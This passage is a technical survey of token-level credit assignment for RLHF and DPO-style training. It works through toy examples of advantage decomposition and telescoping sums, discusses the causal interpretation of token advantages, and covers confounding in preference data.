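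In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, which used Gemma-2-9B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, GPT-4o-mini judged S2T-RLHF better than standard RLHF in about 53% of comparisons, worse in 36.5% and tied in 10.5%. Early in training, the average change in the training objective from one step to the next was 0.0010, against 0.0113 for standard RLHF. Late in training the gap was much smaller, at 0.0072 against 0.0111, and the reported spreads are larger than these averages. The evidence for better responses is therefore stronger than the evidence for greater stability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot correct a faulty reward model and may not suit mathematical proofs or code.

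Chen and colleagues compare S2T-RLHF with two other ways of sharing the reward. Chan and colleagues (2024) use the reward model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each token to compute the score. Chen and colleagues object that attention may not reflect what a token caused. SCAR, by Cao and colleagues (2025), uses Shapley values, another rule from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all possible orders of adding the tokens.

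Suppose a reward model scores an empty response 0, *a* alone 0.5, *d* alone 0.1, and *ad* 0.2. Adding *a* raises the score by 0.5 without *d* and by 0.1 with it, so the Shapley value of *a* is the average, 0.3. Adding *d* changes the score by 0.1 without *a* and by −0.3 with it, so its value is −0.1. The values add up to 0.2 and, unlike positive shares, can give tokens in one response opposite signs. But they compare the response with incomplete versions of itself, not with what the policy would otherwise have written. The value of *a* also depends on the *d* that follows it, so Shapley values are not guaranteed in general to pass the gradient test. Chen and colleagues criticize them for being sensitive to noise in the reward model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF beat SCAR by a narrower margin, losing 43.1% of comparisons and tying 8.8%.

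### Weights inside a preference loss

Other methods put token weights into DPO or a similar loss. These methods train on a fixed set of comparisons instead of estimating a policy gradient, so the equal-gradient proof does not apply, and the weights can change which model the training favours.

*T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gets token rewards from the language model itself. The model is shown the response and asked for a better version, then separately for a worse one. A token that is three times as likely under the first request as under the second gets a reward of 3/4 − 1/2 = +0.25. All rewards lie between −0.5 and +0.5. The training loss is the DPO loss plus a term that makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

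Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of these rewards may not agree with the annotators' preferences, so they keep the whole-response loss and use the token rewards only as weak guidance. They report gains over DPO of up to 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 on Arena-Hard. TIS-DPO, by Liu and colleagues (2024), instead multiplies each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a weight. It estimates the weight from the token's probabilities under two contrasting models, one leaning towards good responses and the other towards bad ones. Liu and colleagues argue that DPO suits data in which every token of a response has the same expected reward, and that the weights correct for data in which expected rewards differ between tokens. They report better results than DPO on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation.

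Selective preference optimisation (SePO) gives most tokens a weight of zero. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a small model with DPO and compute its log-ratios. They then train a larger model on only the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. On Arena-Hard, LLaMA2-Chat-13B won 15.5% of comparisons after SePO, 13.5% after DPO and 14.7% after SimPO. SimPO is the fairer comparison because, like SePO, it has no reference model in its loss and adjusts for length.

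Leaving tokens out explains little of this gain. When Yang and colleagues varied the fraction of tokens used, LLaMA2-Chat-7B's length-corrected win rate rose from 8.37% with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half, then stayed at about 14.7%, so the remaining tokens made little difference. Selection mattered more with poorer data. On HH-RLHF, SePO raised the 13B model's Arena-Hard score from 12.0% to 13.6%, while DPO lowered it to 10.6%. SePO did less well on mathematics and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning. Poor selection can also do harm: when the small model had too little data, the larger one ended up worse than before training.

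### Preference signal in early tokens

The simplest way to weight a token is by its position. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of both responses in every comparison, trained reward models on what was left, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
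| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Training on the first half of a response worked about as well as training on the whole, or better. DPO gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% with the first half and 21.1% with the first quarter. However, the totals don't show some large changes by question type. On Skywork, accuracy on chat questions fell from 81% to 73% when the reward model was given only first halves, while accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 70% to 78%.

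Temporal decay builds this pattern into the loss. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) multiply each token's log-ratio in DPO by γᵗ, where t is the token's position and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.37 at position 100 and 0.007 at position 500. They justify the decay by arguing that DPO changes a model's early tokens most, that models are very confident about later tokens, and that a good beginning makes the rest easier to get right. They report gains over DPO of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard.

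Centring supports part of this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9, that token's advantage cannot exceed 0.1, because the value before it already includes 90% of the value after it. Late tokens that the policy predicts confidently can therefore receive little positive credit. An unlikely mistake near the end can still have a large negative advantage. In the example about Australia's capital, the reward depends entirely on the last token.

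If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula and the comparisons cover every response, the loss with the decay has the same solution as RLHF with a penalty of βγᵗ for leaving the reference model at position t, so the penalty is weakest at the end. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5 in the two-token example, the best model writes *c* after *a* with probability 0.832, compared with 0.690 for DPO's best model. The probability of *a* hardly changes, from 0.693 to 0.692. The smaller updates to late tokens may matter more on a limited dataset, and Shao and colleagues have evidence that the method works there. But γᵗ is hard to interpret as a measure of how much a token contributed.

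The truncation experiment also doesn't show that early tokens caused the preference. If one response in a pair comes from a weaker writer, its opening may reveal this, and a reward model can learn to recognise the writer even when the serious errors come later. Qi and colleagues have no theory of why the signal appears early. They also warn against taking their result as advice, because a model trained on truncated responses may score better on benchmarks while moving further from what people value.

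## When the sum of token advantages is exact

An exact split of the reward can be feasible even though a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Each response passes through only 100 prefixes, so checking that the advantages are centred at all of them involves 100 × 50,000, or 5 million, next-token terms. In *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe the same reduction for language agents, which are models that act by writing commands. With K tokens in the vocabulary and n tokens in a command, the agent makes n choices among K tokens instead of one choice among Kⁿ commands.

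The 5 million terms cover only a single response, and the split doesn't shrink the tree of all prefixes. At each unfinished prefix, K − 1 advantages are free and centring fixes the last one. Counting the free advantages over the whole tree and adding V(x) gives Kⁿ numbers, as many as there are possible responses. In the two-token example there are four: V(x), the advantage of *a*, and the advantages of *c* after *a* and after *b*. The split can therefore reproduce any reward, but for the same reason it doesn't make an irregular reward easier to learn.

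### Telescoping and next-token probabilities

A correct total doesn't determine the individual token advantages, as the two-token example showed. *PAWS* (2026) describes the same problem in advantage functions fitted to comparisons between segments of behaviour. Its method therefore applies the fitted function only to whole segments, including during policy training.

An autoregressive model adds something that telescoping lacks, a known probability for every next token. One run of the network on a prefix gives all 50,000 of them. Anyone can then turn an arbitrary function f of the prefix and next token into a centred one by subtracting its average:

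A(s, a) = f(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) f(s, a′), summing over all next tokens a′

Pan and Schölkopf describe this construction, which keeps estimated advantages centred even while they are still inaccurate.

The known probabilities are only those of each token given the tokens before it. Suppose an observer of the two-token example reads the second token first. The 40% of responses that end in *c* have an average reward of 0.95, and those that end in *d* average 0.10. Learning that the second token is *c* therefore raises the expected reward from 0.44 to 0.95.

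| Response | First token, read forwards | Second token, read forwards | First token, read backwards | Second token, read backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | +0.16 | +0.40 | +0.05 | +0.51 |
| ad | +0.16 | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.34 |
| bc | −0.24 | +0.60 | −0.15 | +0.51 |
| bd | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

Both readings add up to the reward, and each is centred for its own order. But the backward reading requires the probability of the last token given only the prompt, which means summing over every sequence the model might have written before it. This is easy for two tokens, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sum for a 100-token response has 50,000⁹⁹ terms.

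### Several agents acting at once

The same freedom of order appears in work on teams of agents. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that act at the same time and share one reward. Their multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(a₁, …, aₙ)

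The term for agent m is the expected return given the first m actions, minus the expected return given only the first m − 1. Each expectation averages over the actions not yet given. This is another telescoping sum, and it holds for any fixed order of the agents. Kuba and colleagues stress that the lemma, unlike several earlier methods, does not need to assume that the team's value function breaks up into separate parts.

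In the lemma's setting, each agent chooses independently once it knows the state, so averaging over the missing agents is equally simple in every order. Because tokens depend on earlier tokens, the lemma's proof works for text only if the averages use the right conditional probabilities, which the model supplies only in the order of writing.

Kuba and colleagues show why later terms must take earlier actions into account. Two agents draw numbers from bell curves with means of −0.25 and 0.25, and their reward is the product of the two numbers. Suppose each agent can move its mean by 1. The expected reward rises from −0.06 to 0.19 if only the first agent moves its mean, to 0.75, or if only the second does, to −0.75. If both make these moves, the expected reward falls to −0.56. But if the second agent takes the first one's move into account, it raises its mean to 1.25 instead, and the expected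 reward is 0.94. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) still uses the lemma to bound how much a team improves.

### Effects that ignore the other tokens

A simpler kind of sum gives each component one score, whatever the others are. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, use it for combinations of medical treatments. They write the action-value of a combination as

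Q(s, a) = q₁(s, a₁) + q₂(s, a₂) + … + q_D(s, a_D)

Each term depends on the patient's full state but on only one treatment. For 100-token responses to one prompt, this form would have 4,999,901 free numbers instead of 10⁴⁷⁰. This simplification requires an assumption about the reward.

Tang and colleagues prove that the form is exact if the state transitions, the rewards and the policy all split into matching separate parts. Their counterexamples show that none of these conditions is necessary. But when there is only one decision and no later state, the form is exact only if the components don't interact. For whole responses to a fixed prompt, the reward must therefore be a sum of separate scores, one for the token at each position.

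The two-token example happens to have such a reward. Scoring *a* as 0.2, *c* as 0.8, and the other tokens as 0 reproduces all four rewards. These scores differ from the token advantages. The score of *a* is 0.2 higher than that of *b*, while its advantage is 0.40 higher (+0.16 against −0.24). The other 0.2 comes from the model writing *c* half the time after *a* but a quarter of the time after *b*.

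Now suppose a model writes two bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5, and earns a reward of 1 only if they differ. The average reward is 0.5, and it remains 0.5 given either bit alone, so every context-free effect is zero. The best additive prediction is 0.5 for all four responses, which explains none of the reward's variance of 0.25.

The sum of the sequential advantages is exact here too. The first bit leaves the expected reward at 0.5, so its advantage is zero. The second bit determines the reward, so its advantage is +0.5 or −0.5, with a variance of 0.25, which is the entire variance of the reward. If the model wrote the bits in the opposite order, the other bit would get all the credit, even though the reward depends on both bits in the same way.

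Credit can also move between tokens while their order stays the same. Suppose the model writes 1 as its second bit with probability 0.9, whatever the first bit was. A first bit of 0 then raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, and a first bit of 1 lowers it to 0.1. The first bit now accounts for 0.16 of the reward's variance and the second for 0.09, because the second bit is predictable and the first therefore largely determines whether the two differ.

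An inexact sum can still be useful. In a simulation of sepsis, Tang and colleagues compared the additive form with a model that treated all eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and ventilation as separate actions. The additive form was not exact, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affect blood pressure in the simulator. When the data came from randomly chosen treatments, the additive form still did consistently better with fewer than about 5,000 simulated episodes, because it had less to learn. With more data the other model did better, since extra data cannot remove the additive form's error from leaving out the interaction. Tang and colleagues advise against the additive form when an interaction works against the separate effects, as when two drugs each raise blood pressure but lower it together. Such interactions are common in text, where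 whether the word "not" improves an answer, for example, depends on the words around it.

### Tool outputs, user turns and noisy labels

The telescoping sum for a response assumed that a token fully determines the next prefix. When a model calls a search tool, the tool's output also enters the text, and the model can't fully control it. Let o be the output that follows token y after prefix s. The action-value of y is now an average over possible outputs, and the change in value has two parts:

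Q(s, y) = E[V(s, y, o)], averaging over o

A = Q(s, y) − V(s)

B = V(s, y, o) − Q(s, y)

B is the luck term. Adding A and B gives the whole change in value from s to the text after the output, so the sum telescopes again:

r(x, y) = V(x) + (A₁ + … + Aₙ) + (B₁ + … + Bₙ)

B is zero wherever no outside text arrives. Pan and Schölkopf interpret B as the advantage of an imaginary player called nature, which chooses what the environment does next. B's terms average to zero under the environment's probabilities, just as the token advantages do under the policy's.

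For example, a model answers a question from memory half the time and searches the other half. Answering from memory has an expected reward of 0.5. The search finds a useful page with probability 0.6 and a useless page otherwise. The expected reward is 0.9 after a useful page and 0.3 after a useless one, so the expected reward of searching is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The value of the prompt is the average of 0.5 and 0.66, which is 0.58. The advantage of searching is therefore +0.08, whichever page comes back. The luck term is +0.24 for the useful page and −0.36 for the useless one. If the model gets the useless page and still answers correctly, its answer adds +0.70, and the total is 0.58 + 0.08 − 0.36 + 0.70 = 1, compared with 1.36 without the luck term.

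A developer could instead credit the search with the whole change in value, which is +0.32 or −0.28 depending on the page. The sum is then exact without a separate luck term, and the credit averages +0.08 over many searches. In any single response, though, the credit also reflects which page the search engine happened to return.

User turns work the same way, with the user's reply as o. The user may have intentions that the model can't see. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* handles hidden information by defining values in terms of everything the agent has observed so far. The sum then stays exact, and the luck term accounts for what a reply reveals about the user's intentions.

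The luck term in that paper also covers randomness in the reward, so it can account for a noisy label. If annotators prefer a response 90% of the time, the final luck term is +0.1 when an annotator picks it and −0.9 when an annotator rejects it. Calculating this term requires knowing the 90% rate, which can't be determined from a single label.

Luck terms are harder to estimate than token advantages because developers know the model's next-token probabilities but not the probabilities of a tool's outputs or a user's replies. Pan and Schölkopf approximated the missing average with a second network that sorts outcomes into a small number of types. The later paper reduced the computation this takes by predicting compact summaries of the next observation. On 47 Atari games, its agent performed about as well as Rainbow, an established game-playing method, with a tenth of the data. A person can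 reply to a chatbot in far more ways than an Atari game can continue, so this result is only weak evidence that the approximation would work for conversations.

The sum holds for text from any behaviour policy, but this does not guarantee that the separate terms can be recovered from data. The same paper proves that the solution is unique on the histories the target policy can produce, provided that the behaviour policy can also produce all of them.

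### Penalties, length limits and sampling settings

If training penalises each token for departing from the reference model, leaving the penalty out of either the values or the token's own term stops the terms from averaging zero at each prefix. If V covers only the judge's reward but each term includes its token's penalty, the terms still add up to the total return minus V(x), but they average −β × KL at each prefix, where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference model at that prefix. If V includes the penalties but each term leaves out its own token's penalty, the average is +β × KL. This is why the soft advantages in the two-token example average about +0.02 under the optimised model.

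The sum can still be exact under a length limit if V accounts for the limit. When the judge scores whatever the model has written by 1,000 tokens, a cut-off text counts as a finished response, and V is the average reward over texts written under that limit. The sum can be wrong if V is calculated as though the model could always finish. If a cut-off response then gets a reward of zero and its last prefix had a value of 0.6, the sum is 0.6 too high, and no token caused the difference.

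Developers may also stop a response early to save computation. The advantages so far then add up to the value at the cut minus V(x), so the value at the cut can replace the missing reward. Pan and Schölkopf use this in their training objective, which works on short stretches of a trajectory. The sum is exact if the value at the cut is correct, and any error in that value changes the sum by the same amount.

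Sampling settings change the target policy. Developers often change the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, or exclude unlikely tokens. Suppose the sampler in the two-token example discards every token with a probability below 0.3. The model can then write only *d* after *b*, so V(b) falls from 0.2 to 0 and V(x) from 0.44 to 0.36. The advantage of *a* rises from +0.16 to +0.24.

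A developer mixes two policies if they estimate values from text written with this sampler but centre the terms with the model's original probabilities. After *b*, the terms for *c* and *d* are +0.8 and 0. Their average is +0.2 under the original probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, but zero under the sampler's probabilities of 0 and 1. If a person writes *bc*, the terms add up to its reward under either set of probabilities (0.36 − 0.36 + 0.8 = 0.8), so the developer can't detect the mistake by checking the total.

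### Discounting within a response

With a discount factor γ and a single reward at the end, a token's advantage is γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), except that the last token's is r(x, y) − V(sₙ). The sum still telescopes if each advantage has the right power of γ:

A₁ + γA₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Aₙ = γⁿ⁻¹ r(x, y) − V(x)

But the method splits the discounted reward. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward for a 500-token response is about 0.7% of the final reward, the same factor as in temporal decay. A correct 100-token response therefore counts more than fifty times as much as a correct 500-token one, although the judge rated them equally.

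RLHF usually avoids this problem by not discounting. Language agents, however, take many actions in sequence, each made of several tokens, and discounting between actions can be useful, for example to discourage an agent from wasting time. Wen and colleagues show that applying the same discount between the tokens of one action introduces an error. After the first token of a ten-token command, a discount of 0.95 per token leaves 63% of the command's value. With 128 tokens, it leaves about 0.15%. The error grows with the number of tokens and disappears when the discount within an action is 1. They describe the mistake as assuming that later words in a sentence are more expressive than earlier ones.

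Their method discounts between actions but not within them. In a cooking game and a household simulator with commands of five to ten tokens, it learned faster and more steadily than a version that applies the same discount everywhere. The gap was consistently larger in a coding task with actions of up to 128 tokens, as the theory predicts. It also widened on a household task as they lowered the discount factor within actions from 0.95 to 0.5. Removing the discount between actions as well, by raising that factor from 0.95 to 1, made performance much worse. These training results come from small sets of tasks, but they are consistent with the algebra, which shows that discounting within actions does the damage.

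### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, called masks, and predict a token for every blank at each step, rather than writing from left to right. They keep some of the predictions, mask the rest again and repeat. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* that the probability of a response is then no longer a product of next-token probabilities. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* that it is instead a sum over all the routes by which the model could have reached that text, and that this sum is intractable.

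*Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) treats the partly masked text as the state and the tokens revealed at a step as the action, so the probability of each step can be computed exactly. If V is the expected reward from a partly masked text, the changes in V still telescope along any one sequence of steps, adding up to the final reward minus the value of the fully masked text. Each change belongs to a whole step, which may reveal several tokens.

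Kuba and colleagues' lemma can divide a step's advantage among its tokens, because Kunde and colleagues treat the tokens revealed together as independent given the text before the step. But the lemma doesn't specify an order for the tokens, and here the model doesn't supply one. If a diffusion model reveals the two random bits at once and they differ, the step gets +0.5. The bit counted first gets zero, and the other gets the full +0.5.

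The choice of which positions to reveal is also a decision, so if it is random, an exact split must give it its own advantage. Raajesh and colleagues make this choice partly random and include its probability in the policy gradient. They construct a small problem in which training only the token choices gives no signal in a direction that would increase the reward. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model and responses of 128 tokens, their method solved 37.4% of the problems on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 33.1% for a method that ignored the choice of positions. Their method also changed how the model picks positions during generation, so the extra gradient term may not explain the whole gain.

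Some quantities that researchers call stepwise advantages don't add up to the reward. Kunde and colleagues define theirs as the final reward minus the value before the step. Suppose the value goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.2, and the final reward is 1. Their three advantages are +0.5, +0.4 and +0.8, which add up to 1.7. The changes in value are +0.1, −0.4 and +0.8, which add up to 0.5. Under their definition, the second step gets positive credit even though it lowers the value. The definition gives the right expected gradient, for the same reason that whole-response credit does, but it doesn't divide the reward among the steps.

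Papers on other methods for diffusion models don't claim an exact sum. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) gives a token more weight if it appeared at a step that made the model much more confident about other tokens. *DTCA* (2026) assigns credit to particular tokens at particular steps, on the grounds that a reward for the whole text can't show which early choices helped later ones. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) argues for treating the response as a single unit. Developers often replace the response's unknown log-probability with a lower bound, and the paper attributes the instability of token-level training to using the bound's per-token pieces as if they were left-to-right probabilities.

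Preference data pose a further problem for diffusion models because they contain finished responses but don't record the order in which the tokens appeared. An autoregressive model can split the reward of a response that somebody else wrote, because the text determines every prefix. For a diffusion model, the same text could have been produced in many orders, and the split can differ for each one.

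## Whether a token advantage is a causal effect

Pan and colleagues argue that a token's advantage measures what the token caused. Numbers can add up to a reward without doing this. The argument starts from the Neyman–Rubin model, which statisticians use to analyse medical trials and other experiments. In this model, the effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome there would have been with another treatment. If a patient recovers in five days with a drug and would have needed eight without it, the drug's effect is to shorten recovery by three days.

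A simple trial has only two treatments, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it isn't obvious which alternative to compare a token with. Pan and colleagues compare each action with "what would have happened normally", an idea that Halpern and Hitchcock develop in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They take the policy's usual behaviour as normal. The effect on the reward r of choosing token a after prefix s is then

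E[r | s, a] − E[r | s]

The first average is Q(s, a) and the second is V(s), so the difference is the advantage.

Pan and colleagues also liken advantages to causal quantities because an action's advantage does not depend on later choices that the action doesn't affect, as in their chain of states. This property is little help in text, where each token permanently changes the prefix. Whether a token's advantage is a causal effect therefore depends on whether the two averages can be compared fairly.

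### When choosing a token is like running an experiment

The average E[r | s, a] describes responses in which the model chose a. A causal effect concerns what would happen if somebody made the model write a. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how the two can differ. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In recordings of the expert, opening box 1 leads to the prize every time. Somebody who opens box 1 without the expert's knowledge finds the prize only half the time:

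P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½

The "do" marks an intervention, meaning a choice that somebody imposes from outside. The prize's location is a confounder because it influences both the expert's choice and the outcome. For an observer who knows the location, the two probabilities are equal.

A language model computes the probabilities of the next token from the prefix, and the sampler picks a token using a random number that is related to the reward only through that token. No such hidden knowledge affects the choice, so each choice of token is a randomised experiment. Among responses that share a prefix, those that continue with *a* differ from the others only by chance and through the effects of *a*. In the two-token example, responses in which the sampler picked *a* have an average reward of 0.6, and forcing the model to write *a* would give the same average.

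Estimating a token's causal effect requires comparing responses that share the same prefix before that token. Responses containing "unfortunately" may score badly across many prompts because the model uses the word when a question has no good answer. Comparing them with all other responses would attribute to the word an effect that comes from the questions.

Pan and colleagues similarly consider only fully observable environments with no confounders, which they say is the main reason they can do without the usual tools for interventions and counterfactuals. They expect more general problems to need more sophisticated methods. Later work extends direct advantage estimation to partially observable environments.

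### Comparing a token with the policy's usual choice

The value V(s) averages over every token the policy might choose, including the one under study. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, separates that token from its alternatives:

A(s, a) = (1 − π(a | s)) × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, not a))

Here Q(s, not a) is the average action-value of the other tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. In the two-token example, *a* has an action-value 0.40 higher than *b*, and the policy samples *a* with probability 0.6. The advantage of *a* is therefore 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16, and the advantage of *b* is 0.6 × (−0.40) = −0.24.

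A token that the policy chooses with probability 1 has an advantage of zero, even if the reward depends on it. Suppose that "Canberra" consists of two tokens, "Can" and "berra", and that the model always writes "berra" after "Can". "Can" then gets all the credit for the right answer, but replacing "berra" with "ada" would change the answer to "Canada" and reduce the reward from 1 to 0. If the target policy always picks the most probable token, every token it writes has an advantage of zero, and V(x) equals the reward.

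A zero advantage correctly indicates that forcing a token would not improve on letting the model choose. But it is a poor measure of how much the token matters in a finished response, because a reader usually wants to compare the token with a plausible mistake.

Halpern and Hitchcock hold that people can agree on what would happen under every intervention and still disagree about the cause because they have different ideas of what is normal. In one of their examples, flowers die in hot, dry weather while their owner is away and a neighbour fails to water them. Rain or watering would have saved the flowers, but some philosophers call only the weather a cause. A token advantage also has an objective part and a chosen part. The judge and the policy that writes the remaining tokens determine each token's action-value, but somebody has to choose what to subtract from it.

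They also distinguish a statistical sense of "normal" from a prescriptive one, meaning what ought to happen. V under the current policy corresponds to the statistical sense. A developer could instead compare each token with the best available choice, as the regret model's optimal advantages do. By that standard, *b* has an advantage of −0.2, because the best response starting with *b* scores 0.8.

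### Total and direct effects

If the model writes the second token itself, writing *a* instead of *b* raises the expected reward by 0.40, which is the total effect. If the second token is held fixed, the reward rises by only 0.20, whichever token it is, and this is the direct effect. The other 0.20 is the indirect effect, which comes from *a* making *c* more likely.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains why such distinctions matter with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, given how patients use aspirin, needs to know its total effect. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's direct effects with and without aspirin. Total and direct effects have corresponding uses in the two-token example.

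| Comparison | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *a* with the policy's usual choice | +0.16 | Judging whether forcing *a* beats leaving the model alone |
| *a* with *b*, and the model writes the rest | +0.40 | Choosing between the two tokens during generation |
| *a* with *b*, and the second token stays the same | +0.20 | Editing one token of a finished response |
| The effect of *a* through the second token | +0.20 | Finding how much of the benefit comes from making *c* likelier |

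Advantages are total effects, but adding them up does not count anything twice. In *ac*, the advantage of *a* already includes the higher chance of *c*. The advantage of *c* covers only the further gain from writing *c* when the model might have written *d*.

When tokens interact, the direct effect of a token depends on which token follows it. If *bc* had a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the direct effect of *a* would be 0.6 with *c* and 0.2 with *d*. Averaging these using the probabilities of *c* and *d* after *b* gives 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30. Pearl calls this kind of average the natural direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes it as changing the treatment while the later variable still follows its distribution under the baseline treatment.

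The total effect in this altered example is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50, which leaves 0.20 for the indirect effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that a direct and an indirect effect that Robins and Greenland defined in 1992 always add up to the total. The size of each effect still depends on which change is made first. Changing the second token's probabilities first, while keeping *b*, would raise the expected reward by only 0.10, which would leave 0.40 for the direct effect.

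Pearl notes that experiments on two groups of patients can't generally measure a natural direct effect, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. With a language model, however, a researcher can repeatedly restart from the same prefix, write *a*, and then insert a second token drawn from the probabilities after *b*. In a longer response, a continuation written for one token often makes no sense after another, and the direct effect then describes text that the model would almost never produce.

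### Average effects and single responses

Halpern and Hitchcock study whether one particular event caused another, such as whether a lightning strike caused a forest fire. An advantage is an average over many possible continuations, so it does not determine how a token affected the reward of one response. Pan and colleagues deliberately leave aside counterfactuals about particular cases.

Suppose the model wrote *ad* and received a reward of 0.2. What it would have written if it had started with *b* depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. One sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes *c* if the number is below the probability of *c*. Since it wrote *d* after *a*, the number was at least 0.5, so it would also have written *d* after *b*, for a reward of 0. In this response, *a* therefore raised the reward by 0.2 compared with *b*.

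Another sampler works the same way after *a*, but after *b* it writes *c* if the number is above 0.75. If *b* had replaced *a*, half the *ad* responses would have become *bc*, with a reward of 0.8, and the other half *bd*, with a reward of 0. The average would have been 0.4, so *a* lowered the reward by 0.2 on average in these responses. Both samplers use the same next-token probabilities and therefore give the same advantages. Chatzi and colleagues (2024) study counterfactual text by fixing the sampling noise in a particular way, but the model's probabilities don't determine that choice.

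### Responses by unknown writers

Preference datasets often contain responses from people or from models whose probabilities nobody recorded. A target policy's advantages are still causal effects for such text, because they depend on what that policy would do after each prefix. But estimates of them based on the dataset's average rewards can be badly wrong.

Suppose half the responses come from skilled writers, who start with *b* 80% of the time and finish with *c* 90% of the time. The rest come from unskilled writers, for whom these rates are 20% and 10%. With the original rewards, responses that start with *b* average 0.59, compared with 0.41 for those that start with *a*. But skilled and unskilled writers both score 0.20 higher when they start with *a*, so *b* looks better only because skilled writers use it more.

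A developer can avoid this error by having the target policy write the continuations after *a* and *b*. If the data cover all the responses, the developer can instead keep the reward of each complete response and weight it by the target policy's own probabilities. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem also shrinks when the model's observations reveal the hidden factor. A long prefix may do this by showing how skilled its writer is.

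Neither solution works if the writer's hidden knowledge also affects the judgement. Suppose an assistant who has seen a calendar tells colleagues whether a meeting is at two or three o'clock. Every recorded answer is right, so "two" and "three" both have an average reward of 1. If the two times are equally common, a model that copies these answers without seeing the calendar will be right only half the time. This is the same problem as in the example of the expert with the boxes. Reweighting complete responses does not help because the calendar is not part of their text.

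### Differences between annotators and users

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two responses as the treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome. They give three conditions that together allow a causal reading of the observed choices:

- The recorded choice is the one the annotator would make if shown that prompt and pair (consistency).
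- No unrecorded factor influences both what an annotator sees and which response the annotator prefers (unconfoundedness).
- Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing (positivity).

Unconfoundedness often fails when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts prefer the technical answer 90% of the time and others 20% of the time. If experts write 80% of the specialised prompts, the technical answer wins 76% of the recorded comparisons on those prompts. If annotators were assigned at random and half of them were experts, it would win 55%. The 76% may still be the right figure for a model that will serve the people who ask these questions, so whether it is biased depends on whose preferences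 the developer wants to predict.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on HH-RLHF, which has separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with different kinds of prompt. They added synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective, then varied how closely the prompt type matched the annotator's objective. When the match was perfect, as in the original data, all three reward models scored just under 55% on unseen combinations, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the match weakened. A model with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective did better than one that received the objective as an input, and training the representation to carry less information about the objective helped further. All three models were given each annotator's objective, which real datasets usually do not record.

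Even without confounding, two features may occur together too often for a reward model to separate them. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built a reward from scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. When the scores had a correlation of 0.6 in training, close to the 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, accuracy was 67.8% on similar data and 59.7% on data where the correlation was negative. They call this a statistical problem because enough data could in principle solve it.

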